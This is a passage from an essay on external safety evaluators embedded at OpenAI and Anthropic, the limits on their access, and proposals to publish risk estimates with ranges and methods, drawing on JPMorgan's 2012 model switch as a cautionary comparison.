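OpenAI's programme is narrower than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects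 to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

Employees may also be afraid to speak. In October, OpenAI fired three people for violating its policies on sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, their colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators, who could then miss realistic estimates like the one NASA's working engineers had.

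Embedded evaluators could notice if a company switched to a method that halved its risk estimate, and METR may publish its own view of the risks at Anthropic. But neither company has a numerical limit for them to check, and the published terms don't let them block a release. Anthropic compares its programme to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. JPMorgan had such examiners in 2012, and it mentioned both the breaches of the limit and the upcoming model in its reports to the regulator. The regulator had legal powers that METR lacks, but did not step in before the losses.

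### Publishing the range and the method

Publishing the estimate would let many more people look for errors, provided that the company gave its assumptions and a range as well as a single figure. The company could still skew the result. Suppose its best estimate is 1 in 100,000, with a range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000. The best estimate meets a limit of 1 in 10,000 but the top of the range exceeds it, so the rule has to state in advance which one counts. If the top counts, the company has a reason to make the range too narrow. Outsiders would then have to check whether its earlier ranges had contained the right answer, which they can do for ransomware but hardly for pandemics.

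A company could also change its method between reports. A simple protection is to require it to report results from both the old and the new method when it does. In April 2012, JPMorgan used a new model to report an average VaR of $67 million for the trading unit in the first quarter. In May, it went back to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million, the same day it announced the first $2 billion of losses. If JPMorgan had been required to report both results, investors would have seen both figures in April.
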